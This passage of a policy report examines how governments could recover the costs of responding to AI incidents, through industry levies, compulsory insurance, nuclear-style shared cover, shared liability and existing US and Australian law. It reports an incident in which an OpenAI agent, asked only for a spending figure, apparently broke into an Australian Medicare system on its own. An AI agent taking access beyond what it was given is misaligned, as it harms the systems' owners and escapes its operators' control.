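If the law made the deployer liable too, the industry's share would fall to $104 million. The fund could instead let all other claimants be paid first, as France did. If only the developer were liable, the fund would then recover nothing and the industry would pay the full $300 million, but victims would receive $130 million more. That seems worth the extra cost, provided that the fund gives way only when a company can't pay everyone. If it also gave way when companies were solvent, they would avoid repaying it.

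### Who may draw on it, and when

The oil fund is a better model for releasing money than the US cyber fund. A senior duty officer at CISA could open an account for an incident and release a first payment, perhaps up to $5 million, without waiting for a cabinet secretary. Larger sums would need the director's approval, and Congress would get a report within 30 days. The test should be reasonable suspicion that an AI system is causing harm or poses a serious threat of it.

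Some of those suspicions will be wrong. A hospital might lose its computers to an ordinary software fault, or an alarming picture might be an old photograph. If investigators find that AI was not involved, responders should not have to return the money they have spent, but general taxes should repay the fund. If investigators can't tell, as may often happen with malicious code, the simplest rule is for the fund to bear the cost up to an annual limit, so that it doesn't slowly become a fund for all cyberattacks.

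Federal agencies, states, local governments and public hospitals should be able to draw on the fund, including for investigation and false alarms. They would have to record their hours, much as oil spill responders do. A county could then get its money back without suing anyone. Small towns are the least able to pay for weeks of overtime first and recover the money later.

The fund should not cover private companies' lost income. The oil fund pays such claims, but it has more than $10 billion and a long record of spills to guide it. In the hypothetical case, a $500 million fund open to all $2.3 billion of losses would have about 22 cents for each dollar lost, and the fire service would have to wait with the other claimants.

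### Flat rates and risk-based rates

A flat levy gives a developer almost no reason to be more careful, because the developer pays the same amount whether or not it buys a safety measure. In the hypothetical case, the $22 million measure is still worth only $10 million to the developer, so the developer does not buy it.

A flat levy could make richer developers less careful if it replaced cost recovery. A company that can pay the full cost of a response has a financial reason to take precautions if it expects to be billed, and it would lose that reason if the fund paid and never billed it. The levy should therefore cover what the government cannot recover, and the fund should bill every responsible company that has money.

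A risk-based levy would charge careful developers less, but the discount would be small if the levy covered only response costs. The measure lowers the chance of an incident by one percentage point, and each incident costs the fund $170 million after recoveries, so a fair discount would be $1.7 million a year. Together with the $10 million, this is still far less than the $22 million price. Most of the harm falls on hospitals, utilities and patients, and there is no reason for the levy to include their losses if the fund does not cover them.

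A discount would have to exceed $12 million to change the decision. A developer with $2 billion of chargeable revenue would pay only $5 million under a 0.25% levy, so no discount could be that large. The government would have to impose a surcharge on developers that lacked the measure, which is closer to a fine than an insurance premium. If officials know that the measure is worth buying, they could require it instead.

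Setting risk-based rates would also be difficult. A 2% annual chance of an incident means one every 50 years on average, so a clean record over five years is weak evidence of low risk. Officials could set rates using practices they can observe, such as whether a developer keeps complete logs, lets untested agents use the open internet or allows outside experts to test its models. But companies would lobby over each item, and some would do whatever earned the discount instead of what made their systems safer.

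A flat rate with one surcharge is a reasonable compromise. Developers that met a short list of published safeguards would pay the normal rate, and others would pay double. The surcharge would not persuade the hypothetical developer to spend $22 million, but it could persuade many companies to keep better logs. Better logs cost less and would make it easier to find out who should repay the fund.

### Small developers and open-weight models

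Small companies should pay nothing. The Sanders bill would apply only to companies with at least $200 million a year in AI receipts, and a response levy could use the same threshold. The levy should apply only to receipts above that amount, so that a company does not face a sudden large bill when it crosses the threshold. At a rate of 0.25%, a company with $201 million in receipts would pay $2,500, and one with $1 billion would pay $2 million. The exemption would lose the fund little money, since a few large companies earn most of the industry's revenue.

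A small developer exempt from the levy would still owe the response cost of an incident it caused. Extending the exemption to liability would encourage large companies to move risky work into small ones. Related companies should also have to combine their revenues when applying the exemption's revenue threshold.

Open-weight developers are harder to charge because many give their models away. Under Casar's bill, a company that deploys an open-weight model would pay the tax if it used the model to cut its workforce costs. That condition suits a tax about jobs but is unrelated to emergencies. A response levy could instead charge cloud companies and others that earn money from running open-weight models, and exempt the publisher unless it sold such a service itself. According to PolicyRisk's summary, Casar's bill also excludes some research and non-profit uses, and a response levy should do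 the same.

Someone who runs a free model on a private computer would still pay nothing, even though the fund would cover an incident they caused. Companies with paying customers would reasonably object that they were subsidising other people's risks, but the subsidy would be small unless such incidents became common, and the alternatives are worse. A charge on every capable chip would reach private users, but also many gamers and scientists who did not contribute to the problem. Making the publisher pay for each download would discourage free releases, and copies would soon appear on sites that did not count downloads.

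## Compulsory insurance and shared industry cover

A levy spreads the cost of an emergency across the AI industry, but it doesn't make the company that caused the emergency better able to pay. Under compulsory insurance, the company pays a premium every year, and after an incident its insurer pays what the company owes, up to the limit of the policy. Drivers and tanker owners already have to show that someone can pay for the damage they might do, and a legislature could require the same of AI developers and deployers.

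### When a policy pays the public's costs

A liability policy pays claims against the company that holds it. It therefore covers a public response only if the company is legally liable for the cost, and under the free public services doctrine the company usually isn't. A law that requires AI developers to carry insurance must also make them liable for response costs, and it should let the government claim directly from the insurer, as the government can from an oil tanker's guarantor. Insurers already cover some small public charges; a standard American homeowner's policy, for example, includes up to $500 for fire department bills.

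Ordinary cyber insurance mostly covers the victim's own losses. After an attack on a hospital, for example, it pays for investigators, data recovery and lost income, and usually for some claims from people whose data the attackers took. If the hospital is public, the policy pays for restoration work that taxpayers would otherwise fund, although taxpayers also pay the premium. The policy doesn't pay the police or CISA, because the hospital owes them nothing. The insurer may then sue the developer to recover what it paid, which adds another claim on the developer's assets.

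In the hypothetical case of the hospitals and water utilities, the developer has $1,000 million and owes $2,300 million, including $300 million for the public response. Insurance would change the result as follows:

| Developer's cover | Government recovers ($ million) | Others recover ($ million) | Taxpayers still pay ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 130 | 870 | 170 |
| $1,000 million for all claims | 261 | 1,739 | 39 |
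| $300 million for response costs only | 300 | 1,000 | 0 |

The small policy does more for taxpayers than a policy over three times as large, because only the government can claim on it. It also helps victims a little. They receive $130 million more than without insurance, because the government no longer competes with them for the developer's assets. The large policy is far better for victims. If the deployer were liable too, its $500 million and the large policy would together pay everyone in full.

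Many policies count legal fees against the limit. If a developer with a $100 million policy spent $40 million of it fighting claims, only $60 million would be left to pay claimants, so a compulsory policy should cover legal fees separately.

### The American nuclear scheme

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when electricity companies were largely unwilling to build nuclear plants without affordable insurance. The Act requires plants to carry cover and caps what the industry can owe for an accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the sums as of July 2025:

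| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The plant's insurers | $500 million per site |
| Shared industry cover | The operators of all 95 reactors in the scheme, after an accident | Up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total |
| Surcharge | The same operators, if a court finds that the first two layers may not be enough | Up to 5% more, or about $750 million in total |
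| Anything above that | Congress decides | No fixed sum |

A single pool of insurers, American Nuclear Insurers, provides the first layer. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, or 0.22% of the cover. Operators pay nothing into the second layer until the damages from an accident exceed the first. The Congressional Research Service (2025) notes that operators then pay the same charge for every reactor of at least 100 megawatts, so a well-run plant pays as much as the one that had the accident.

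The shared money would arrive slowly because the statute, reproduced in OpenJurist's *42 U.S.C. § 2210*, limits what an operator has to pay in any one year to just under 16% of the maximum. At current values that is about $25 million per reactor, so collecting the full $15 billion would take more than six years. If claims come in faster, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can ask Congress to advance the money, and the operators repay it with interest. The Commission can also guarantee the share of an operator that can't pay and take a claim on its plant in return. An AI scheme that collected money after an incident would need similar powers, because responders have to pay their contractors within weeks.

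The Act is unusually clear that the industry must pay the reasonable additional costs that states and local governments incur in responding to a nuclear accident. The industry must also pay their costs in a precautionary evacuation, which an authorised state or local official orders because of an imminent danger, even if no nuclear accident follows. Congress added this wording in 1988. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the state and nearby local governments had sued for their response costs. A federal trial court rejected the claims, but an appeals court revived them.

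An AI law could use almost the same definition. It covers false alarms if the official's decision was reasonable, and the word "additional" probably excludes salaries that a county would have paid anyway. The definition doesn't mention federal agencies' costs, so an AI law would have to add them for CISA to be repaid.

Insurers acted quickly after the accident at Three Mile Island. Cover was available by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave, and adjusters advanced money to evacuated families for living expenses. The insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, roughly half of the $140 million then in the first layer, so the shared layer has never had to cover a large accident.

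The Commission also requires $1.06 billion of separate insurance at each site to stabilise and clean up a damaged reactor, in case the operator can't afford to. An AI equivalent would pay specialists to shut down a bankrupt developer's agents and search its records. Without it, the government might have to do that work while the people who understood the system were losing their jobs.

Nuclear power is easier to insure than AI in one important respect, because all claims from an accident go to the same place. The accident happens at a known plant with one operator, and other American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents. After an AI incident, the insurers of the developer, the deployer and the hospital could each argue that another should pay.

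### Does compulsory cover make companies more careful?

Some of the best evidence on how insurance pricing affects safety comes from underground fuel tanks. Federal law requires tank owners to show that they can pay for leaks, and many states set up funds that met this requirement for a flat fee, whatever the tank's condition. Michigan's fund ran out of money in the mid-1990s, and owners there had to turn to private insurers, who charged more for tanks that were more likely to leak. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) uses 14 years of records from individual sites to compare Michigan with neighbouring states that kept their funds. The switch to private insurance reduced leaks by more than 20%, which prevented over 3,000 leaks in eight years and saved more than $400 million in cleanup costs and environmental harm.

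Only one state made the switch, so something else that changed in Michigan may explain part of the difference. An owner who expects a higher premium after a leak may also be slower to report one. The study is better evidence for charging by risk than for making insurance compulsory, because owners in every state had to have some kind of cover. It suggests that a flat AI levy would do less for safety than private insurance, provided insurers could judge a developer's risk as easily as they can judge a tank's.

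Oil and gas companies in Texas have to plug their wells when they finish with them, but some go bankrupt first and leave the state to do it. In the early 2000s, Texas began to require a bond, or an equivalent guarantee, from nearly all of these companies. With a bond, a financial firm promises to pay if the company doesn't. The amount ranged from $25,000 for up to ten wells to $250,000 for 100 or more. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) found that after the change, small firms' environmental records improved substantially while their production fell. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records.

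An earlier version of Boomhower's paper found that about 6% of producers left the market immediately, mostly small firms that were more likely to have poor environmental records. Among those that stayed, the smallest 80% cut oil production by about 4% on average, and the largest 20% were unaffected. Part of the improvement therefore came from careless firms leaving rather than from others taking more care. Taxpayers, who would have had to pay to plug the wells, benefit either way. Losing a small firm could matter more in AI, since a start-up with little money may still be careful and have a better product than its larger rivals.

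### The lesson from cyber insurance

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) are much less hopeful in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*. They argue from the history of cyber insurance that insurers often fail to make their customers safer. Insurers can easily see a company's size and industry but have trouble judging how well it protects its systems. Careful customers therefore get little reward, and insurers limit their own losses through exclusions. Wolff adds in Tufts Now that judging a company's cyber risk can require deep technical expertise and intrusive access to its systems.

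This objection matters for the hypothetical developer's $22 million safety measure, which cuts the annual chance of an incident from 2% to 1%. With a $1,000 million policy and premiums that track risk, the measure would save the developer $10 million in premiums and another $10 million in expected losses to its own assets. That total of $20 million is less than the measure costs. The savings would exceed the cost only if assets and cover together exceeded $2,200 million, which would require a policy larger than $1,200 million. Adding the $300 million response policy to the $1,000 million one would also be enough, because it would raise the savings to $23 million.

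If premiums depended only on the developer's size and industry, the measure would earn no discount. It would save the developer the same $10 million as it would without insurance, so the developer would not buy the measure. Insurance could even make the developer less careful about smaller incidents. A developer with $1,000 million has a good reason to prevent a $200 million incident, but much less reason if an insurer will pay for it and charge the same premium regardless. A large deductible, the part of each loss that the policyholder pays, would preserve some of that incentive.

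Trout accepts that insurers will struggle to price each AI company's risk, but points out that they can also refuse to cover a company that lacks basic protections. Cyber insurers have done this with multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity as well as a password. The threat of refusal works best when the customer can't switch to another insurer. With a $1,000 million policy, the $22 million measure would still cost the developer $2 million more than it saved, so the developer would prefer an insurer that charged a higher premium and didn't require the measure. A single insurer that every developer had to use could require it anyway.

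Insurers can also make a public investigation harder. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), Trout, Koyejo and colleagues from insurers, universities and AI companies warn that a company and an insurer trying to limit liability sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers. Investigators' findings then stay secret because they might prove negligence. A government that depends on the developer's records to trace an incident should make handing them over a legal duty that no insurance contract can weaken.

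### AI cover on sale in 2026

Most insurance cover for AI agents is unintentional. Trout and colleagues report that in March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to risks from AI agents was in policies that neither mentioned nor excluded AI. Insurers have begun to add explicit exclusions. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have filed their own, and state regulators have approved more than 80% of such filings.

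A few insurers now sell policies that explicitly cover AI failures such as invented information and leaked data, with limits of up to $50 million. In the hypothetical case, a $50 million policy covering all claims would raise the government's recovery from $130 million to $137 million. The $300 million response policy would be six times the largest limit now sold, though several insurers could share it.

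The biggest developers also have trouble finding enough cover. Tufts Now cites a 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had been unable to buy as much as it might need for lawsuits over emerging AI risks. Some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money instead. That would do little to help a government recover its response costs, because the money would normally remain among the assets that all the company's creditors could claim.

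Exclusions may also be hard to enforce. An insurer normally has to prove that an exclusion applies, and Wolff notes that it is often difficult to show whether AI wrote a piece of malware. This difficulty, which also makes it hard to bill a developer, may therefore help a hospital collect on its ordinary cyber policy.

### Setting a price without past losses

Insurers prefer to set prices from years of claims, but AI has produced few useful ones, and old claims will go out of date quickly. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of tasks AI agents can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months. They would rely more on technical tests of each system than on past losses.

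Nuclear insurance gives some reason to think that insurers can estimate the risk of rare accidents. A 1981 study calculated from premiums that insurers expected serious core damage about once in every 400 years of reactor operation, while the leading government-commissioned estimate was once in 20,000 years. According to Trout, later accident data showed that the insurers were closer. But they had been inspecting a small number of similar plants, while an AI developer may change its product several times a year.

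Insurers have done worse with dangers they had not thought about. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American commercial policies typically included terrorism at no extra charge, and the attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion. Cyber insurers have fared better. In 2017, the year of the destructive NotPetya attack, their losses were only about a third of their premiums. That figure understates the insurance industry's losses from cyberattacks, because property insurers that had not meant to cover such attacks bore much of NotPetya's cost.

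Insurers charge more when they are unsure of the risk. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects an AI catastrophe policy with a limit of up to a few hundred million dollars to cost about 6% to 10% of that limit each year. At those rates, the hypothetical developer would pay $18 million to $30 million a year for the $300 million response policy, compared with a fair price of $6 million. A government could lower the price by sharing what it learns with insurers. Trout and colleagues suggest that it give them summary scores from classified tests of advanced models, which no private company could carry out.

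### One fault, many claims

Insurance is cheapest when customers have accidents at different times. An insurer that covers 100 deployers, each with a 1% chance per year of a $10 million claim, can expect to pay $10 million in an average year. If the risks are independent, it will face five or more claims about once in 300 years. If all 100 deployers use the same model and one fault affects all of them, the average is still $10 million, but once in a century the insurer has to pay $1 billion at once.

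AI is much closer to the second situation. Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models for more than 80% of business use. They suggest that insurers for now exclude losses caused by a fault in the underlying model, since no single deployer can control such a fault.

The exclusion makes sense for insurers, but it would leave the public exposed to the incidents that need the largest response. It would also be hard to apply, because an investigator might have to run the same instructions on the bare model to find out whether the fault lay in the model or in what the deployer had added. If deployers can't insure against a faulty model, a law requiring cover for response costs should put that part of the duty on the model's developer.

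### A narrow mandate for catastrophes

Trout has proposed the most detailed compulsory scheme. He would require only the few most advanced developers to buy insurance, and only against specified catastrophes such as the failure of critical infrastructure. Each would need at least about $2 billion of cover from an insurer with a strong financial rating, and could not use a captive insurer, a subsidiary that insures only its own parent. Trout's employer, an AI insurer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, would probably gain from a larger market for AI insurance, although it did not fund this research.

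Insurers would probably not offer that much cover on their own. Trout expects the market to fail somewhere above $500 million. The government would therefore encourage developers to set up a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. If developers couldn't agree on one, the government would make insurers pool their money and offer the cover jointly, which would cost developers more.

A mutual insurer could employ engineers who understand the models, and its members would have a reason to check on one another because they would share the losses. American nuclear operators have a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, that covers damage to their own plants. Members must belong to an industry body that inspects plants, and the insurer uses the inspection results to set premiums. Trout considers this an unusually successful case of an industry policing itself. The arrangement began only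 after the Three Mile Island accident, though, and it works alongside a regulator that can take away a plant's licence.

A $2 billion policy would pay every claim in the hypothetical case, and if premiums tracked risk, the developer would buy the safety measure. But the premium could be hard to afford. At 6% of the limit, a rate insurers gave for much smaller policies, it would be $120 million a year for a developer with $1 billion of assets. Trout thinks the major developers could afford high premiums, and suggests any smaller ones in the scheme could carry less cover.

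The narrow mandate would not have paid for any of the public responses described so far, because the Medicare breach, the false alarms and the stalled robotaxis were all much too small. Trout rejects a broader mandate with limits of around $100 million, because many policyholders with small policies would give insurers little reason to work on safety. That objection is fair if the aim is to prevent disasters, but a modest policy is enough to pay the response bills for most incidents. It is most useful for small deployers with no money of their own, and a law could require them to carry it even if doing so would not make AI much safer.

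Trout also describes emergency containment by the government as a cost that AI companies pass on to the public. This is partly true even if the government recovers its money, as it largely did after Deepwater Horizon, because the companies still rely on its staff and funds during the emergency. Insurers of AI companies could take over some of this work. Nuclear insurers already stand ready to send claims staff and relief money after an accident, and cyber insurers keep technical specialists under contract. This would reduce the public bill, but only public officials could order an evacuation or decide which hospital to help first.

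An earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024), proposed that developers alone should be liable for AI catastrophes, up to a limit, whether or not they had been careless. Victims would know whom to sue, and insurers would not have to keep money ready for several lawsuits over the same event. Without insurance, this rule would hurt the government in the hypothetical case by removing its claim on the deployer's $500 million. With $2,000 million of cover, the government would not need that claim. The developer could still be allowed to seek a contribution from the deployer afterwards, which would give the deployer a reason to be careful.

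### Making rivals pay the shortfall

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that if a leading AI company causes a catastrophe and can't pay for all the damage, the other leading companies should pay the rest. Riskier companies would pay more, under a formula that might include computing power, model size and AI revenue. American states use a similar arrangement to protect the customers of failed insurers.

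Suppose nine other developers pay equal shares. In the hypothetical case, they would have to pay $1,300 million, or about $144 million each. The government would recover its full $300 million and the victims all their losses.

Friedman hopes that companies would then watch one another and share safety tools. In the hypothetical example, if one developer bought the $22 million measure, it would save $10 million and each of the other nine would save about $1.4 million, for a total of about $23 million. The nine could profitably pay $12 million of the cost between them, so sharing could work. But it might fail without somebody to organise them, because each has only $1.4 million at stake and would rather let the others contribute.

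The nuclear industry's experience supports that doubt. Operators have had to cover one another's accidents since Congress added the shared layer in 1975, but Trout notes that they had no effective system for policing themselves until after Three Mile Island. Annual premiums to a mutual would remind companies of the risk more often than a bill that may never come.

Companies might also take less care if their rivals would pay for part of the damage. Friedman's main answer is that rivals would pay nothing until the responsible company had spent everything it could. The hypothetical developer would lose its whole $1,000 million first, as it would under ordinary liability. He also considers making rivals pay earlier if a bankruptcy would interrupt important safety work. That exception would be easy to abuse, since any large developer could claim to be doing such work.

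Shared liability covers only what the responsible company legally owes. Friedman says it depends on effective liability law. For response costs, that requires a statute. As with Superfund, dividing a small bill among several companies could cost more than the bill itself.

### The government as last insurer

Some disasters would be too large even for the whole industry to cover. Trout and colleagues think private insurers could cope with AI catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars, though with difficulty. They suggest several layers of cover, starting with ordinary insurers and an industry mutual. Catastrophe bonds would come next. These pay investors a high rate of interest, but the investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens. The last layer would be a government backstop, a promise to pay losses above what private parties and insurers cover.

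The bonds would probably add little at first, because they make up only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market. The paper also presents Price-Anderson as a model in which the government pays the top layer, but for large reactors the present law only requires Congress to review the accident and do what it finds necessary. An AI law could leave the government's share undecided in the same way, but insurers and victims would not know in advance what it would pay.

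After the September 2001 attacks, insurers excluded terrorism or raised their prices sharply, and some airlines and builders could not meet their lenders' insurance requirements. In 2002 Congress required commercial insurers to offer terrorism cover and promised that the government would share the cost of a major attack. Under the terms in force since 2020, each insurer first pays losses equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums for the kinds of insurance the program covers. The government then pays 80% of the rest, until total losses reach $100 billion, and can recover some of the money through a surcharge on policyholders.

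The programme helped bring insurers back, but the government charges them nothing in advance. Trout cites evidence that it made American insurers less careful than those in countries with similar schemes. It would also suit many AI incidents poorly. The law covers acts that people commit to coerce the public or influence the government, so an AI agent's accidental shutdown of a water utility would not qualify. The programme's payments also go to insurers rather than to the fire service.

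*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, by Trout, proposes that the government charge developers in advance for its promise to cover losses. Developers would pay a fee each time they trained a model above a certain size, based on the risk of disaster. Officials would estimate that risk by surveying experts, including the developers. Each expert would also predict how the others would answer, and would earn more for answers that proved more common than the group had predicted. In theory, this rewards honesty as long as most of the other experts are honest too. A developer's own answers would not be used to set its fee.

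The survey is an ingenious way to get information that only developers have, but there is still little evidence that it works. Charging for training would also miss much of the danger of an ordinary incident, which depends on how a company uses its model. The Medicare breach, for example, had little to do with what it cost to train the model. Trout would spend the fees on safety research, which may prevent some disasters but would leave no money in reserve, so taxpayers would pay for the response when one happened.

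A national backstop for response costs would partly have the federal government reimbursing itself. If insurers paid the first $300 million of a response and the federal government paid the rest, federal taxpayers would bear the same cost above $300 million as they would if federal agencies had paid for their own work. The backstop is worth more to states and counties, because a county that knew it would be repaid could hire contractors on the first day, without waiting to find out whether the developer was solvent.

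## What a government can claim from an AI developer now, and what pending bills would change

An AI developer currently owes a government very little for an emergency response, and an insurer pays only what its customer legally owes. A public agency can try to recover its costs under computer-crime law, negligence, public nuisance or strict liability, but each excludes some costs or requires proof the agency may not have. Several bills before the US Congress would make AI developers liable for more of the harm they cause, but the bills deal mainly with victims and penalties.

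### Computer-crime law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, lets anyone who suffers a loss from a violation, including a government body, sue the violator. The claimant usually needs at least $5,000 of losses within a year and has two years to sue. Losses include the reasonable cost of responding to the offence, assessing the damage and restoring data and systems, as well as income lost while a service was down.

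The definition covers costs to victims, and many of the bodies that respond to an emergency are not victims of the intrusion. Suppose public bodies divided their $300 million of spending in the hypothetical case of the hospitals and water utilities like this:

| Spending | $ million | Does it count as a loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring public hospitals' and utilities' own computers | 100 | Yes |
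| Help and investigation by CISA and the police | 50 | Doubtful, because nobody broke into their systems |
| Moving patients and delivering water | 150 | Probably not |

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read "loss" in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act as referring to harm to computers and data. The Act also bars lawsuits under it over negligently designed software. If a criminal used a model to attack a hospital, the developer could cite that rule against a claim under the Act that it should have built better safeguards.

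After a criminal conviction, a judge can order the offender to repay victims without a separate lawsuit. This restitution covers damaged property and victims' expenses from taking part in the investigation or prosecution. In *Lagos v. United States* (2018), a lender spent almost $5 million, much of it on its own investigation of a fraud. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the offender did not have to repay it, because the law covered only government investigations and criminal proceedings.

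A public hospital that hired forensic specialists before calling the FBI would therefore probably have to pay for them itself. It could recover the cost of helping the FBI, and perhaps of restoring damaged systems. The FBI generally could not recover its own costs, because courts treat investigating crime as the government's normal work. The Court did not decide whether the cost of a private investigation is recoverable if the government asked for it, so a hospital would be wise to get any such request in writing.

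### An agent that nobody told to break in

The main hacking offences in the Act require that someone intentionally gained access without permission or intentionally caused damage. In the Medicare breach, OpenAI asked its agent for a spending figure, and nobody at the company appears to have told it to break in. The law does not treat an AI system as a person with intentions, and the rules that make a company responsible for what its employees do were written for people.

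A prosecutor could argue that the company knew a break-in was practically certain, or deliberately avoided finding out. That would have been hard to show in June 2026, but it becomes easier each time a company's agents break into something and the company keeps running them with the same access.

Federal disaster law has the same gap. Under the Stafford Act, anyone who intentionally causes a presidentially declared emergency or major disaster must repay the federal government's reasonable response costs. A criminal who used an AI agent to disable water utilities could owe these costs, but a developer whose agent did it by accident would not. Congress could create a basic cost-recovery law by removing the intent requirement for AI incidents. States and counties would still need their own right to recover costs, as would federal agencies in incidents too small for a presidential declaration.

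### Negligence and public nuisance

A government could instead argue that the developer was careless, for example because it let an untested agent use the open internet. Even if a court agreed, it would not usually award compensation for purely economic loss, meaning money lost by someone who has suffered no injury or property damage. In 2019 the California Supreme Court applied this rule to local businesses that lost customers when thousands of residents moved out because of the Aliso Canyon gas leak. A county that pays overtime after an agent disables somebody else's water utility is in a similar position, and it also has to overcome the free public services rule.

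Public hospitals have a better claim for damage to their own equipment. But an intruder can make a computer useless without physically damaging it, and courts disagree about whether lost data counts as damaged property.

Courts limit claims for economic loss because such claims could otherwise multiply almost without end. A water outage costs every restaurant in the city money, and then their suppliers lose money too. A statute limited to public response costs would avoid this problem, because only a limited number of agencies could claim and they could document what they spent.

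Public nuisance is a broader claim, for unreasonable interference with a right the public shares. Disabling a city's water supply fits that description well, but courts disagree about whether a nuisance claim can recover the cost of public services. In 2002 the Ohio Supreme Court let Cincinnati proceed with such a claim against gun makers, partly because the alleged harm was continuing. In 2004 the Illinois Supreme Court rejected a similar claim by Chicago.

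More recent cases over opioids have favoured companies. In 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson, partly because the company did not control its drugs after selling them. Ohio's highest court ruled in 2024 that state law barred nuisance claims over the sale of products. A developer that runs its own agent has far more control over it than a drug company has over a pill it has sold, so the Oklahoma court's reasoning would help the publisher of an open-weight model more than it would help OpenAI.

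Opioid companies nevertheless agreed to settlements worth more than $50 billion, because thousands of governments were suing at once and the companies could not be sure of winning. A single town with a $50,000 bill from one AI incident could not put that kind of pressure on a developer.

### Strict liability for dangerous activities

American courts impose strict liability for a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. To decide whether an activity qualifies, they ask, among other things, whether it carries a serious risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and whether it is uncommon. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argued in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should also impose strict liability for training and deploying advanced AI, as an abnormally dangerous activity.

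His main reason is that nobody knows how to make these systems reliably safe. Under a negligence rule, a claimant has to identify a precaution the developer should have taken, and there may not be an accepted one. Strict liability leaves the search for precautions to the developer. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, adds in a model bill on product liability that only developers have access to the design choices, training data and test results that determine whether an AI model is safe.

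A court could answer that AI is now in everyday use and that its danger depends on how people use it. The same model can draft letters or control a water plant, whereas blasting is dangerous wherever it happens. Weil can reply that very few companies train the most advanced models, even if millions of people use them. That seems right, but judges have been slow to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities.

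Accepting Weil's whole argument would do little to help governments recover response costs. Strict liability of this kind normally covers physical harm, so it would not apply to the Medicare breach. A county's overtime costs would still be an economic loss.

Weil also proposes using punitive damages to make developers take account of disasters too large for them to pay for. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of causing a moderate accident and a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The catastrophe's expected cost is $1 million. To make the developer bear that cost, a court would add $100 million to the damages for a moderate accident, because the accident has only a 1% chance of happening.

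This is a clever answer to the judgment-proof problem, but a jury would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. The Supreme Court has also indicated that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation. If the moderate accident caused $5 million of harm, the developer would probably pay no more than about $45 million in punitive damages.

### Fines and repayment

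Punitive damages and fines punish a company, while repayment covers what somebody else has spent. The difference matters most when the company is bankrupt. If a court liquidates an American company, a fine that does not compensate the government for an actual loss ranks behind ordinary debts. In the hypothetical case, a $300 million fine on the developer would bring in nothing, while a repayment claim that ranked equally with the victims' claims would bring in $130 million.

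Liability insurance often excludes fines, so if a law relied on penalties, the government might be unable to collect from the developer's insurer even if the developer had a large policy.

### Cosmos 954

Canada once billed the Soviet Union for an emergency response. In January 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet surveillance satellite with a nuclear reactor on board, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canadian and American teams searched for the pieces for months. Canada spent almost C$14 million and claimed C$6,041,174.70, leaving out costs it would have had anyway. In 1981 the Soviet Union agreed, without accepting liability, to pay C$3 million, which was about half of the claim and about a fifth of what Canada had spent.

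Canada had an unusually strong legal position because it and the Soviet Union had both joined a 1972 treaty that makes a country strictly liable for damage its space objects cause on the ground. But the treaty defines damage as death, injury, or loss of or harm to property, so it was unclear whether the cost of searching for debris qualified. Canada argued that radioactive debris had made part of its territory unfit for use. An AI law could avoid this dispute by naming search, investigation and containment as recoverable costs.

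No similar treaty makes the United States pay when an American company's AI agent breaks into a foreign computer. Australia would have to claim from OpenAI itself.

Australia could sue in the United States, though it would still have to prove intent. The computer-crime law there protects many foreign computers, and foreign governments can generally bring claims. The two-year limit can run from when the damage was discovered, which would give Australia until about September 2028. The costs of confirming the breach and checking for further damage would probably count as losses, unlike the costs of the taskforce and the policy review.

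An Australian court might be more sympathetic to a negligence claim, because Australian law is less strict about economic loss. In 1976 the country's High Court let the oil company Caltex recover extra transport costs after a dredge broke a pipeline owned by someone else. Services Australia would also have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty and had been careless.

If OpenAI refused to pay an Australian judgment, Australia might have to enforce it in California, where OpenAI is headquartered. California's statute on foreign money judgments excludes fines and other penalties. An order to repay A$1.5 million could therefore be worth more to Australia than a much larger fine, at least against a developer with no assets there.

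### The criminal inquiry and planned law in Australia

When The Straits Times published *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* in late September 2026, police action over the Medicare breach was still only a possibility. No charges appeared to have followed by early December. Sparke Helmore, an Australian law firm, has examined how the country's criminal and privacy laws might apply to unauthorised access by AI.

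Intent is again the problem, because Australia's Criminal Code requires that the offender intend to cause access to restricted data and know that the access is unauthorised. Prosecutors can attribute intent to a company whose culture encouraged or tolerated the offence, an argument that American prosecutors would lack in most cases. They would still need evidence that OpenAI had tolerated break-ins before August, when it says it found this one.

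If prosecutors won, Australia could recover more than the United States could in a similar case. Australia's federal Crimes Act lets a court order an offender to repay any expense the government incurred because of the offence. That wording is broad enough to cover much of the cost of an investigation.

The Australian government plans AI laws from 2027. It has said it will make companies report AI breaches, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). The announced plans do not appear to include repayment of response costs.

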